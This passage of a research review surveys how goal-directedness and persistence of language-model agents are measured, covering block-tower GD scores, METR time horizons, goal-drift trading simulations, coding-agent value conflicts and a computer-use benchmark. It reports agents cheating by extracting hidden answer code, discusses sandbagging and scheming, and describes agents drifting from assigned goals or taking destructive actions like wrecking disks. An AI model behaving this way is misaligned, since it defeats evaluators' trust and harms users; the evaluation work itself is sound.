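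Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: three Gemini models, three GPT models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used 30 random seeds for every task and subtask, with three, four and five blocks. They excluded runs that the model did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. Such runs were rare for the larger and newer models, but excluding them could inflate the score of a weak model that failed to finish.

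### Where the models fell short

Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, although both appeared to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and the Combined task. Several models reached full goal-directedness on Cognitive Effort, a task that requires no measuring.

The clearest shortfall was in measurement. Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and the type of larger task made little difference. In one Combined run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, but went ahead without doing so. At least three of its five readings were too high, because they exceeded the maximum block height of 10 cm, and the pair of towers it built was suboptimal.

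Taking fewer readings can also be efficient. In another run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured four blocks once each, then measured the two that looked tallest three more times each. It averaged 2.5 readings per block and built the best possible tower. A builder only has to know which blocks are tallest, so it gains little by measuring a clearly short block again. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that fewer readings would be justified if the models still arranged the blocks optimally, but most did not. The finished tower is therefore better evidence of low goal-directedness than the number of readings.

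GD also differed from task performance. No model completed Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high GD on it because they built about as well in the larger task as in the building subtask alone. The GPT-4 models were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement but did no better than the other models on the larger task, so their GD was lower. Everitt and colleagues suggest that models may be less impatient with a subtask at the end of a larger task, such as building, than with one at the start.

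The models came in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness depends on the model as well as the task. But three of the tasks use the same subtask results for listing, evaluating and selecting arrangements, so a mistake in estimating one of those abilities would shift a model's score in the same direction on all three. The ordering also provides little evidence about whether broader models pursue goals more strongly, because it covers only eight models from three companies.

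### Prompts that encourage or discourage

If a model holds back some of its ability, encouragement might bring it out. Everitt and colleagues tested this on Gemini 2.0 Flash in the Information Gathering task. In some runs they added "Really go for it" to the instructions, and in others they told the model that its answer didn't matter. The model built better towers when encouraged and worse ones when discouraged, especially with five blocks. Even when encouraged, it fell far short of what its measured abilities would have allowed.

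A larger experiment found a similar imbalance. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) put ten motivational messages before tasks drawn from a set of 1,305, ranging from writing code to counting to a billion. One message promised a $1,000 reward, and another said the task was probably too difficult and effort would make no real difference. A language model then graded the answers. Two of the five models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, were also among Everitt and colleagues' eight.

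The discouraging messages reduced both effort and overall performance in all five models. Messages meant to motivate helped only some models in some cases, and affected effort more than the quality of the result. Threatening to take money away worked better than offering it for every model except Llama 3.1. Discouragement may have a larger effect because models usually work near their limits on short tasks, where they can get much worse but only slightly better. Nahum and colleagues did not measure what each model could have achieved, so their results cannot confirm this.

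Discouraging prompts are also ambiguous, and GD does not correct for this. A model that reads "there is no point in trying hard" may conclude that the user wants a quick answer. In giving a shorter answer, it would then be following a different instruction, and it could be pursuing what the user seems to want as strongly as before.

### Rebuilding a tower and repeating a measurement

Everitt and colleagues compared GD with two simpler tests that don't require an estimate of attainable performance. In the falling-tower test, the model has to stack 15 blocks, but the tower collapses when it reaches a height the experimenters chose. The model is told that strong winds caused the collapse, and it can stop or start over. The score is the average height the model reaches.

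After its tower fell at five blocks, an older version of GPT-4 Turbo concluded that building might not be feasible and stopped. Gemini 1.5 Pro's tower fell at 11 blocks, but the model wrote that it was determined to finish and built all 15 on its second attempt. In the main set of models, those more likely to rebuild tended to have higher GD, except among the Gemini models.

This test measures persistence directly, but a model may stop because it predicts that every tower will collapse, which would make starting again pointless. It has just received a message that the wind is making construction very difficult. An evaluator could check for this by asking the model to estimate its chance of success before it chooses whether to continue. Stopping after a high estimate is better evidence of weak goal pursuit than stopping after a low one.

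The other test counts how many readings a model takes when its only task is to estimate a block's height. It resembles the progressive ratio task in psychology, in which each further reward requires more work and the experimenter records when the person gives up. Here each further reading takes the same effort but reduces the error by less. For an 8 cm block, the typical error of the average is 0.8 cm after one reading, 0.4 cm after four and 0.2 cm after 16.

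Ranking the models by their median number of readings gave much the same order as ranking them by GD, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The mean showed much less of a pattern because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action. Everitt and colleagues note that a high count could reflect either this habit or deliberate care.

The count also shows that the method is inconsistent. Everitt and colleagues treat a model's accuracy at estimating heights as part of its ability when they calculate GD, but in this cross-check they treat the number of readings, which affects that accuracy, as a sign of its motivation. A model can take unlimited readings without penalty, so one that stops after five has not shown how accurate it could be.

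### Whether subtasks reveal full ability

If a model uses less than its full ability on the subtasks as well as on the larger task, GD overstates its goal-directedness. Suppose model B in the earlier example could measure as well as model A, but took few readings in both tests. Its attainable tower would be 18 cm and its true GD would be 1.5 / 3 = 0.5, but the evaluator would still calculate 1. GD therefore measures how much less of its ability a model uses in a large task than in a small one.

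Everitt and colleagues argue that small subtasks require less goal-directedness, and point out that models fell short on the larger tasks. This shows that the subtasks brought out more of the models' ability than the larger tasks did, but perhaps not all of it. An evaluator could get a better estimate by trying several prompts and using the best result, or by requiring 20 readings of every block in the subtask. If the model's accuracy improved greatly, the original subtask had underestimated its ability.

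The model also has to understand how the subtasks fit together, or poor planning will look like lack of effort. Judging by the logs, the models nearly always understood this, including that they had to measure the blocks before arranging them. However, all of them needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best, so the instructions included a statement that the problem effectively required checking every possibility. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* takes a similar precaution by testing an agent's basic abilities before interpreting its behaviour.

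A task may also be harder than its parts for reasons unrelated to motivation. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. They then named one word per turn, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The prompt supplied the plan and all the necessary knowledge. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but by the 15th turn it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

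Small error rates account for part of this decline. If every step succeeds with probability p and the model never corrects itself, it completes t steps without an error with probability p<sup>t</sup>. A model that is 99 per cent accurate at each step has an even chance of at least one error after about 69 steps, while one that is 99.9 per cent accurate reaches that point after about 693. Testing a single step 30 times would often fail to distinguish the two models, because the less accurate one would pass every trial about 74 per cent of the time. An evaluator who treated both as perfect at the subtask would mistake the errors that build up over a long task for weak goal pursuit.

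Sinha and colleagues also found that models made more errors as a task went on. When they inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes later than the length of the conversation alone would cause. Larger models were no less susceptible, but past mistakes did not affect "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. In a single turn, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps, while Claude 4 Sonnet could carry out 432.

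Everitt and colleagues partly checked for this kind of problem by having the Gemini models do the subtasks in sequence in one conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so a long context does not fully explain the shortfall. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some conditions. The check left out the GPT and Claude models and covered tasks with at most five blocks. Evaluators applying GD to a day of programming would have to test the subtasks at different points in a long session.

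Many real tasks don't divide neatly into subtasks. A programmer's choice of design affects how hard the program is to test, so separate scores for designing and testing may not predict the quality of the finished program. Everitt and colleagues suggest measuring goal-directedness on tasks that do divide and assuming that it carries over to those that don't. Models ranked similarly across their tasks, which gives this assumption some support, but all the tasks came from the same block world. Ideally, they would use hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instead use a mathematical model that covers both abilities and behavioural tendencies and includes a standard model of ability as a special case.

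Finally, GD measures only how strongly a model pursues the goal in the prompt, so a model may score low because it is strongly pursuing a competing goal. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short or finish promptly, and either aim conflicts with measuring a block 20 times. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) similarly suggests that agents explore too little because developers typically optimise them to complete a task with as few interactions as possible.

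### Kwa's objection

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, objected that the measure was already mostly saturated, leaving the best models little room to improve. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored over 95 per cent, and even GPT-4 scored over 70 per cent. Everitt and colleagues instead emphasised that no model was fully goal-directed.

Both descriptions fit the results, but Kwa's matters more for comparing models over time. If a model has a GD of 0.96, its successor can score at most 0.04 higher, however much more persistent it is. If each score has a margin of error of 0.05, an evaluator could not tell the two apart. Kwa concluded that evaluators need tasks on which current models are not goal-directed to tell whether future models are more goal-directed than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

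Making each step harder would not necessarily solve this, because it lowers the attainable result as well as the actual one. A better test would contain many parts that a model handles well individually but might neglect when given all of them. For example, suppose an agent finds 98 per cent of errors when given a single invoice but only 60 per cent when given 200. If random guessing finds almost none, the agent's GD is about 0.60 / 0.98 = 0.61, which leaves plenty of room for a more diligent model to score higher.

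Kwa still thought a low GD score from a normally goal-directed model could warn evaluators that a test has not brought out the model's full ability, or that the model is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). This would work only if the model did not also sandbag on the subtasks. Kwa was less convinced that GD could help predict scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims against its developers' wishes, because scheming probably depends on a different kind of goal-directedness that involves more reasoning about means and ends.

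### Newer models and noisy measurements

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the GD experiment on newer models, although Everitt and colleagues released their code. Their results also exclude thinking models, which often made up the environment's responses instead of waiting for them. Leading models now routinely reason before they act, so scores from early 2025 are a poor guide to how fully current agents use their abilities.

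*Failing to Explore* (2026) provides newer evidence on whether models gather enough information. Simple explore-then-exploit strategies consistently beat language models on its interactive tasks, however many actions were allowed. In a task that required finding the highest point of a hidden landscape, models often settled on a local peak early and spent most of their remaining actions near it. This resembles building a tower after taking one reading per block, but the comparison with simple strategies does not account for what the models could have done.

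*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) tested more recent models on a problem much like measuring blocks, but with a limit of 60 measurements. The models searched for the best of 160,000 imaginary proteins. Measurements had a typical error of 7.3 per cent, so a high reading could be due to a good protein or to luck. At each step, the model could test a new protein or retest an old one, and at the end it had to choose one.

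The table shows results on an artificial landscape where the best protein had a value of 8.76. The simple rule in the last row repeatedly tried small changes to the best protein it had found so far and retested that protein a fixed number of times per round.

| | Share of measurements spent on retesting | True value of final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 |
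| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 |

The models used very different shares of their budgets for retesting, yet all chose a worse protein than the simple rule did. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 chose almost perfectly among the proteins they had tested, but had tested too few. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the simple rule, but then often chose a protein it had measured only once. A test that only counted repeated measurements would rank Gemini 2.5 Flash as the most goal-directed of the five and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the least, although their final choices were almost equally good. When measurements use up a limited budget, evaluators should compare the number a model takes with the number that would produce the best result.

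Karim and Keon also investigated why three of the models retested so much. A running summary of past readings or a description of the landscape barely changed their behaviour, but a list of ten promising untried proteins sharply reduced retesting in all three. In a separate test based on data from a real protein, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates without the list. Their final choices improved greatly with it. This suggests that they retested old candidates because they had trouble thinking of good new ones, which is a limit on ability. The list had little effect on GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

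Gemini 3.1 Pro's failure is harder to classify. It sometimes wrote more than 16,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning before a single round of measurements, so it was not simply saving effort. But in 78 per cent of its runs on the artificial landscape, it based its final choice on one reading. It may have been unable to tell how misleading one reading could be, or it may have been able to tell and failed to act on it. A subtask in the style of Everitt and colleagues could help decide between these explanations, by giving the model a short list of proteins with their readings and asking which to measure again before choosing.

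## Testing whether an agent keeps to its goal

Persistence means continuing to pursue the same goal despite setbacks, distractions and competing demands. A model may use its full ability for ten minutes and still abandon the goal after three hours, or as soon as someone makes a good case for a different one. Finishing a long task takes some persistence, as Soares argued, but it mainly shows that the model had the necessary skill and encountered no strong reason to stop.

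### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of performance on long tasks is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent can complete with a given probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the average time of the successful attempts as the length of the task. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

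$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the agent has an 80 per cent chance of completing a three-hour task and a 20 per cent chance of completing a 48-hour one.

Time horizons have grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave estimates of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the second estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. In November 2026, METR published a new evaluation with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish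 a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report in The Information and writes that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

These figures measure how long tasks take people, not how long an agent spends on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour task might take an agent three hours. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another problem.

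A long time horizon is therefore some evidence of persistence. But METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and nobody tries to talk the agent out of them. Suppose two agents have 12-hour horizons, and halfway through a job a colleague emails each of them to suggest that a different feature would be more useful. One agent finishes the original feature and the other builds the new one. Their time horizons don't reflect this difference because METR's tasks contain no such email.

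The horizon also depends on which goal the evaluator counts. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
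| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The first and last of the three estimates differ by a factor of about 24, and METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. A model that breaks into the hidden tests may be pursuing a passing score very persistently while neglecting the task its user set, and a single success rate cannot represent both.

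Even as a measure of ability, the time horizon needs to be interpreted carefully. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the systems. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend in horizons is more robust than the estimate for any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

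### The design of a persistence test

A persistence test makes it harder or less attractive to continue, and compares the result with a run in which nothing interferes. The evaluator can build one in five steps:

1. Assign a goal, and choose a rival goal that requires different actions, so that the agent's behaviour shows which one it is pursuing.
2. Check that the agent can carry out every action the assigned goal requires, including any change of course.
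3. Run the task without interference, as a control.
4. Run it again with more steps, irrelevant requests, setbacks or arguments for the rival goal, first separately and then together.
5. Repeat every version many times with matching random events, and compare the outcomes.

The control matters because an agent may fall short of the goal even when nobody is pressing it to do anything else. Time and pressure also need separate conditions because they can reinforce each other, as in this invented example of an agent that must keep customer records private.

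| | No pressure | Colleagues argue for sharing the records |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 95% of actions keep to the goal | 90% |
| 50 steps | 85% | 50% |

Length alone causes a decline of 10 percentage points, and pressure alone causes a decline of 5. Together they cause a decline of 45 points, which is 30 more than the sum of their separate effects. An evaluator who ran only the short version with pressure would conclude that persuasion barely affects the agent.

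The pressure must not be a legitimate new instruction. If the person in charge tells the agent to share the records, an agent that shares them is following instructions, and a test that counted this as a lapse would reward agents for ignoring such instructions.

### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, used this kind of design to measure goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal during a long task. A language model manages a portfolio for a fictional financial firm, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each group of stocks serves only one of those goals. Every simulated quarter, the agent sees new prices and can trade. In the pressured runs it also receives news stories and emails that favour the other goal, and sometimes unrelated technical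 questions, but never an order to change its goal.

The researchers scored the agent's purchases by comparing each pressured run with a control:

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

In this formula, GD stands for goal drift, not capability-conditioned goal-directedness. φ<sub>b</sub> is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its goal in the control run, and φ<sub>e</sub> is the share in the pressured run. If the shares are 0.90 and 0.65, the drift is 0.25. Counting negative differences as zero biases the average upwards. Suppose pressure has no effect, but chance raises the share by 0.1 in half the pairs and lowers it by 0.1 in the other half. The average difference is zero, but the average drift score is 0.05. Evaluators should therefore also report the signed difference.

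Arike and colleagues ran four models 20 times each under 30 quarters of pressure. When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to pursue profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to reduce emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in every case. With the simpler instructions, the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from profit, scoring above 0.9. They may have reasonably taken a bare instruction to make money as compatible with listening to worried investors. The researchers also found that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value.

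In a second experiment, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily, then notice that the fund had reached a target and return to reducing emissions. The first phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the evaluation covered the next ten quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, although it sometimes kept a few stocks that it should have sold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 quarters. All the models were more likely to keep unsuitable stocks than to buy new ones, so measuring only purchases would have missed much of the drift.

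Arike and colleagues ran two further experiments to investigate the cause of the drift. In the first, they replaced the initial phase with an equally long run of a single repeated token, which should produce the same drift if the cause is the distance between the instructions and the current step. Drift was much lower in nearly every case. In the second, they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, apparently because the models continued the pattern of earlier responses instead of following their instructions. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant.

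### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading simulation with newer models. They measured the state of the portfolio in each quarter instead of adding up all the purchases:

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{rival}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

The B terms are the amount invested in line with the assigned goal, the amount invested in line with the rival goal, and the total amount available. An agent with three quarters of its money in the right stocks and one quarter in the wrong ones scores 0.25. An agent that drifts and later corrects its whole portfolio scores zero again, whereas a cumulative score would still count the earlier lapse. Money left in cash counts as half drift, so an agent that only hesitates to invest also scores above zero.

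Every model except GPT-4o mini, which the researchers included for comparison, showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. This is a large improvement on the 2025 results, but the two sets of scores are not directly comparable because Menon and colleagues used more explicit instructions and left out the unrelated questions, which tended to trap agents in long exchanges.

The newer models did much worse when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted.

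| Situation in the trading simulation | Models that consistently kept or returned to the goal |
|---|---|
| 30 quarters of pressure | All seven newer models and variants |
| Takeover after GPT-4o mini drifted under pressure | GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini |
| Takeover after a goal switch at quarter 16 | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) |
| Takeover after a goal switch at quarter 32 | GPT-5.1 |

Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally increased the drift they had inherited. Other models identified the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old stocks. Results also varied considerably between runs of the same model (see the next section). Part of the measured drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini often kept old holdings until the instructions explicitly included them in the budget, after which it followed the goal consistently.

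A model that takes over a run inherits both another model's style and a record of bad decisions, so a useful control would be a takeover from an agent that had kept to the goal. Arike and colleagues tried a similar test and found that GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs than when it continued its own. Most of the differences for individual phase lengths were not statistically significant.

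Susceptibility also depends on the environment. In a second simulation, the agent had to rank insured emergency patients ahead of uninsured ones. Messages and deaths among critical patients put pressure on it to rank by medical need instead. Menon and colleagues measured drift as the share of pairs, each with one insured and one uninsured patient, that were in the wrong order. Two insured and two uninsured patients make four such pairs. If the agent alternates between the groups, starting with an insured patient, one pair is wrong and the drift is 0.25. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o mini under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, which may explain why the other models recovered. The newest models in both simulations date from 2025, so the scores may not hold for current agents.

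### When the goal conflicts with trained values

An agent may keep to some goals better than others. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested this by giving coding agents 12 successive requests, in random order, to add functions to a program. An instruction file favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security. In half of the experiments, comments in the code argued for the other value, in tones ranging from a friendly tip to a notice from the legal department. The researchers then swapped the two values and ran both versions again, ten times for each model.

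When the instructions favoured efficiency and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini's violations rose from zero to 100 per cent by the ninth request. With the roles reversed, it drifted little. When it was instructed to export customer records without anonymising them, comments favouring privacy also raised its violations from zero to almost 100 per cent. An evaluator who had assigned only security or privacy goals would have called GPT-5 mini highly persistent.

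Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke its instructions without pressure, but it did when comments appealed to privacy or to the danger of storing passwords in code. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, compromised privacy by exporting identifiable records after comments argued that this would improve the results. It told the user what it had done.

GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly broke an instruction to put test passwords in the code, even in the unpressured runs, where there were no comments against it. An automatic search of the code counted these as violations, but a second language model, which read the runs for deliberate departures from the instructions, found none. Saebo and colleagues suggest that the agents were failing to follow the instruction correctly. Without both the unpressured runs and the second check, an evaluator might have mistaken these errors for a change of goal.

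### Running a simulated business

The trading and coding tests make the agent choose between two goals at every step. Vending-Bench, an open-ended simulation that Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson introduced in 2025, is closer to ordinary work. The agent manages a vending-machine business, and a run can exceed 20 million tokens, hundreds of times the length of the trading simulation. Menon and colleagues cite it as evidence that models vary greatly in how well they follow a complex goal over a long period, and that even capable models can fail catastrophically.

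Such a simulation reveals problems that a ten-quarter test would miss, but the final bank balance is a poor measure of persistence. A manager that sets bad prices every day may end with the same balance as one that runs the business well for six months and then neglects it. To tell them apart, the evaluator could record the balance daily, then restart the agent with a fresh memory from the day before the decline. If the agent recovers, its accumulated memory probably caused the decline. If it fails again, that day's problem may be too hard for it. Adding a tempting side project would test whether the agent returns to the business after an interruption.

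### Persistence and mechanical repetition

An agent can also appear persistent because it keeps repeating the same actions. In the falling-tower test, rebuilding the tower could show determination or a failure to consider anything else. Psychologists separate the two in animals by making a reward less valuable. They let a rat that has learned to press a lever for food eat its fill, then give it another chance to press. If it presses much less, it was working for the food, and if it presses as often as before, it has probably formed a habit.

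The same approach works for a language model agent. Suppose the agent is copying 500 files to a backup disk, and the evaluator changes the situation after the first 200.

| Change | Agent pursuing a backup | Agent repeating a routine |
|---|---|---|
| None | Copies the remaining files | Copies the remaining files |
| A complete backup already exists elsewhere | Stops or asks whether to continue | Copies the remaining files |
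| The disk fails but another is available | Uses the other disk | Retries the failed disk |
| No disk has enough space | Reports the problem | Retries indefinitely |

The two agents look the same only in the first row, which is the case most long-task benchmarks test. The agent should discover each change from the environment, for example by reading a log file that lists the existing backup, because a message saying "stop" would only test whether it follows instructions. The evaluator should also confirm that the agent read the log, for the reasons given earlier about adapting to changed tools.

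In an experiment of this type, Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote their original instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. A test that only compared behaviour with the first goal would have scored both as perfectly persistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it used extended reasoning, and the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. The experiment can't show whether the models that failed to switch overlooked the new instructions or gave more weight to their own past decisions, but either way they weren't keeping to their current goal.

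Older models also had trouble with goals that had become unattainable. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models* (2024), an interim research report, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o bargained with a simulated seller and gained whatever they saved on the asking price. In one version, they were told that the seller accepted only offers above that price, so any purchase would lose money and a sensible buyer could leave. Neither model adjusted its strategy accordingly, even after a reminder that such offers lost value.

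### Blind goal-directedness in computer-use agents

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, studied a broader version of this problem in agents that operate a computer by reading its screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. They use the term blind goal-directedness for a tendency to pursue a user's goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe, reliable or appropriate in context. Their benchmark has 90 tasks, divided equally among three kinds of trap:

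- The request is harmless on its face but harmful in context. For example, the user asks the agent to post the contents of a text file as a comment, and the file contains a death threat.
- The request is ambiguous. The user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but there are two scripts, and choosing one by its name without reading it can delete every file.
- The goal is contradictory or impossible. One user asks the agent to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them, and another asks for a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a disk that cannot hold it.

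For each run, a language model judge, o4-mini, received the agent's reasoning and actions, a text description of the screen at each step, and notes on what to look for in that task. The judge first decided whether the agent had shown a blind intention, and then whether the agent had fully carried out the undesired action.

| Agent | Blind intention, all tasks | Carried out, all tasks | Blind intention, contradictory or impossible goals |
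|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 88.8% | 17.7% | 93.3% |
| o4-mini | 86.6% | 57.7% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 54.1% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.4% | 21.1% | 93.3% |
| Computer-Use-Preview | 73.3% | 43.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 35.5% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% | 70.0% |
| Average | 80.8% | 41.3% | 87.4% |

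Evaluators should score intention separately from ability, as the gap between the first two columns shows. Llama 3.2 11B carried out the undesired action in about a fifth as many tasks as it intended to, while GPT-4.1 did so in nearly two thirds as many. An evaluator who looked only at results would judge Llama much safer than GPT-4.1, although Llama was slightly more likely to form the intention.

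To check the judge, three of the researchers independently labelled 48 of GPT-4.1's runs. The judge's verdict matched their majority verdict in 93.75 per cent of these runs. It flagged every case of blind intention that they found, but about one in eleven of its positive verdicts was wrong. If the same error rate applied to all 90 tasks, GPT-4.1's figure would fall from 84.4 to about 77 per cent. The check covered only GPT-4.1, so the judge may have been more or less accurate on the other agents it marked, including o4-mini.

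Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks through trial runs until they reliably produced the behaviour, so these rates do not estimate how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. Prompts that told agents to consider the context, or to pause and reflect before acting, reduced the behaviour but left substantial risk. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer computer-use agents may do better.

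"Blind goal-directedness" covers behaviours that the definitions in earlier sections would treat differently. An agent that gives everyone access to confidential files follows the literal instruction at the expense of its stated purpose, so pursuing the user's goal more strongly would have prevented the mistake. The agents that attempted the huge partition behaved more like persistent agents. When the graphical tool failed, they tried terminal commands, sometimes damaging the disk so badly that the machine would no longer start. They varied their methods as a goal-directed agent would, but kept trying even though no method could work.

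The benchmark has no matched control for this impossible task, but an evaluator could add one by asking for a 20-gigabyte partition on a disk with plenty of room. An agent that succeeds in the feasible version and stops early in the impossible one is responding to feasibility. An agent that tries the same sequence of commands in both versions has learned how to make partitions but does not check whether they will fit.

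### Keeping to self-selected goals

All these tests assign the goal in advance, so they reveal little about goals that an agent picks for itself. In the potion experiment that Molinaro and colleagues ran, nobody told the players which recipes to learn or rewarded them for learning any. The researchers measured how often a player chose the same potion twice in a row, and how widely its choices were spread, using entropy:

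$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i$$

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the share of rounds in which the player chose potion i. A player that divides its rounds equally among the six potions scores 1.79, and one that always brews the same potion scores 0. A player that spends half its rounds on one potion and divides the rest equally among the other five scores 1.50.

A low score could indicate persistence, depending on whether the player already knows the recipe. Someone who spends 20 rounds on one potion is working towards a discovery only if they haven't solved it yet. To measure persistence, an evaluator would have to count repeated choices separately before and after the first success.

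Most of the models tended to repeat potions, and each model varied little across its 50 runs, whereas people used many different strategies. Asking models to reason step by step, or to answer as if they were the university students in the original experiment, brought them only slightly closer to human behaviour. The difference remained when the researchers replaced potions with acrobatic moves or invented words, and when GPT-5.4 played on a web page identical to the one people had used. The potion story and the text format are therefore unlikely to have caused the difference. However, GPT-5 used minimal reasoning effort in the main experiment and may have been less repetitive at higher settings.

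The experiment shows more about which goals models select than about how firmly they keep to them, because players could change potions in every round and nothing interfered with their choices. To test how firmly a player keeps to a goal, an evaluator could wait until it had chosen an unsolved potion several times, ask it to brew a different one for five rounds, and then let it choose freely again. A control group would continue without the interruption. If the interrupted players returned to the unfinished potion about as often as the control group stayed with it, the interruption had not displaced their goal.

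## Telling a consistent wrong goal from inconsistent error

In the trading simulation, a model that took over a drifted portfolio could behave quite differently from one run to the next, so a single failed run cannot show whether the model was pursuing the wrong goal or acting unpredictably. Suppose a model told to reduce emissions fails in 20 of 30 runs. If it buys oil companies in all 20, the failures have a consistent cause, perhaps a preference for profit. If it buys oil companies in some and fails to trade in others, no single wrong goal explains the failures.

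Runs differ considerably even under identical conditions. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) draws on 60,000 runs of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs in real software. When researchers used one attempt per task to calculate the success rate, it varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which attempt they used. Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their text, and these small differences led to different solutions.

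### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used repeated runs to split a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

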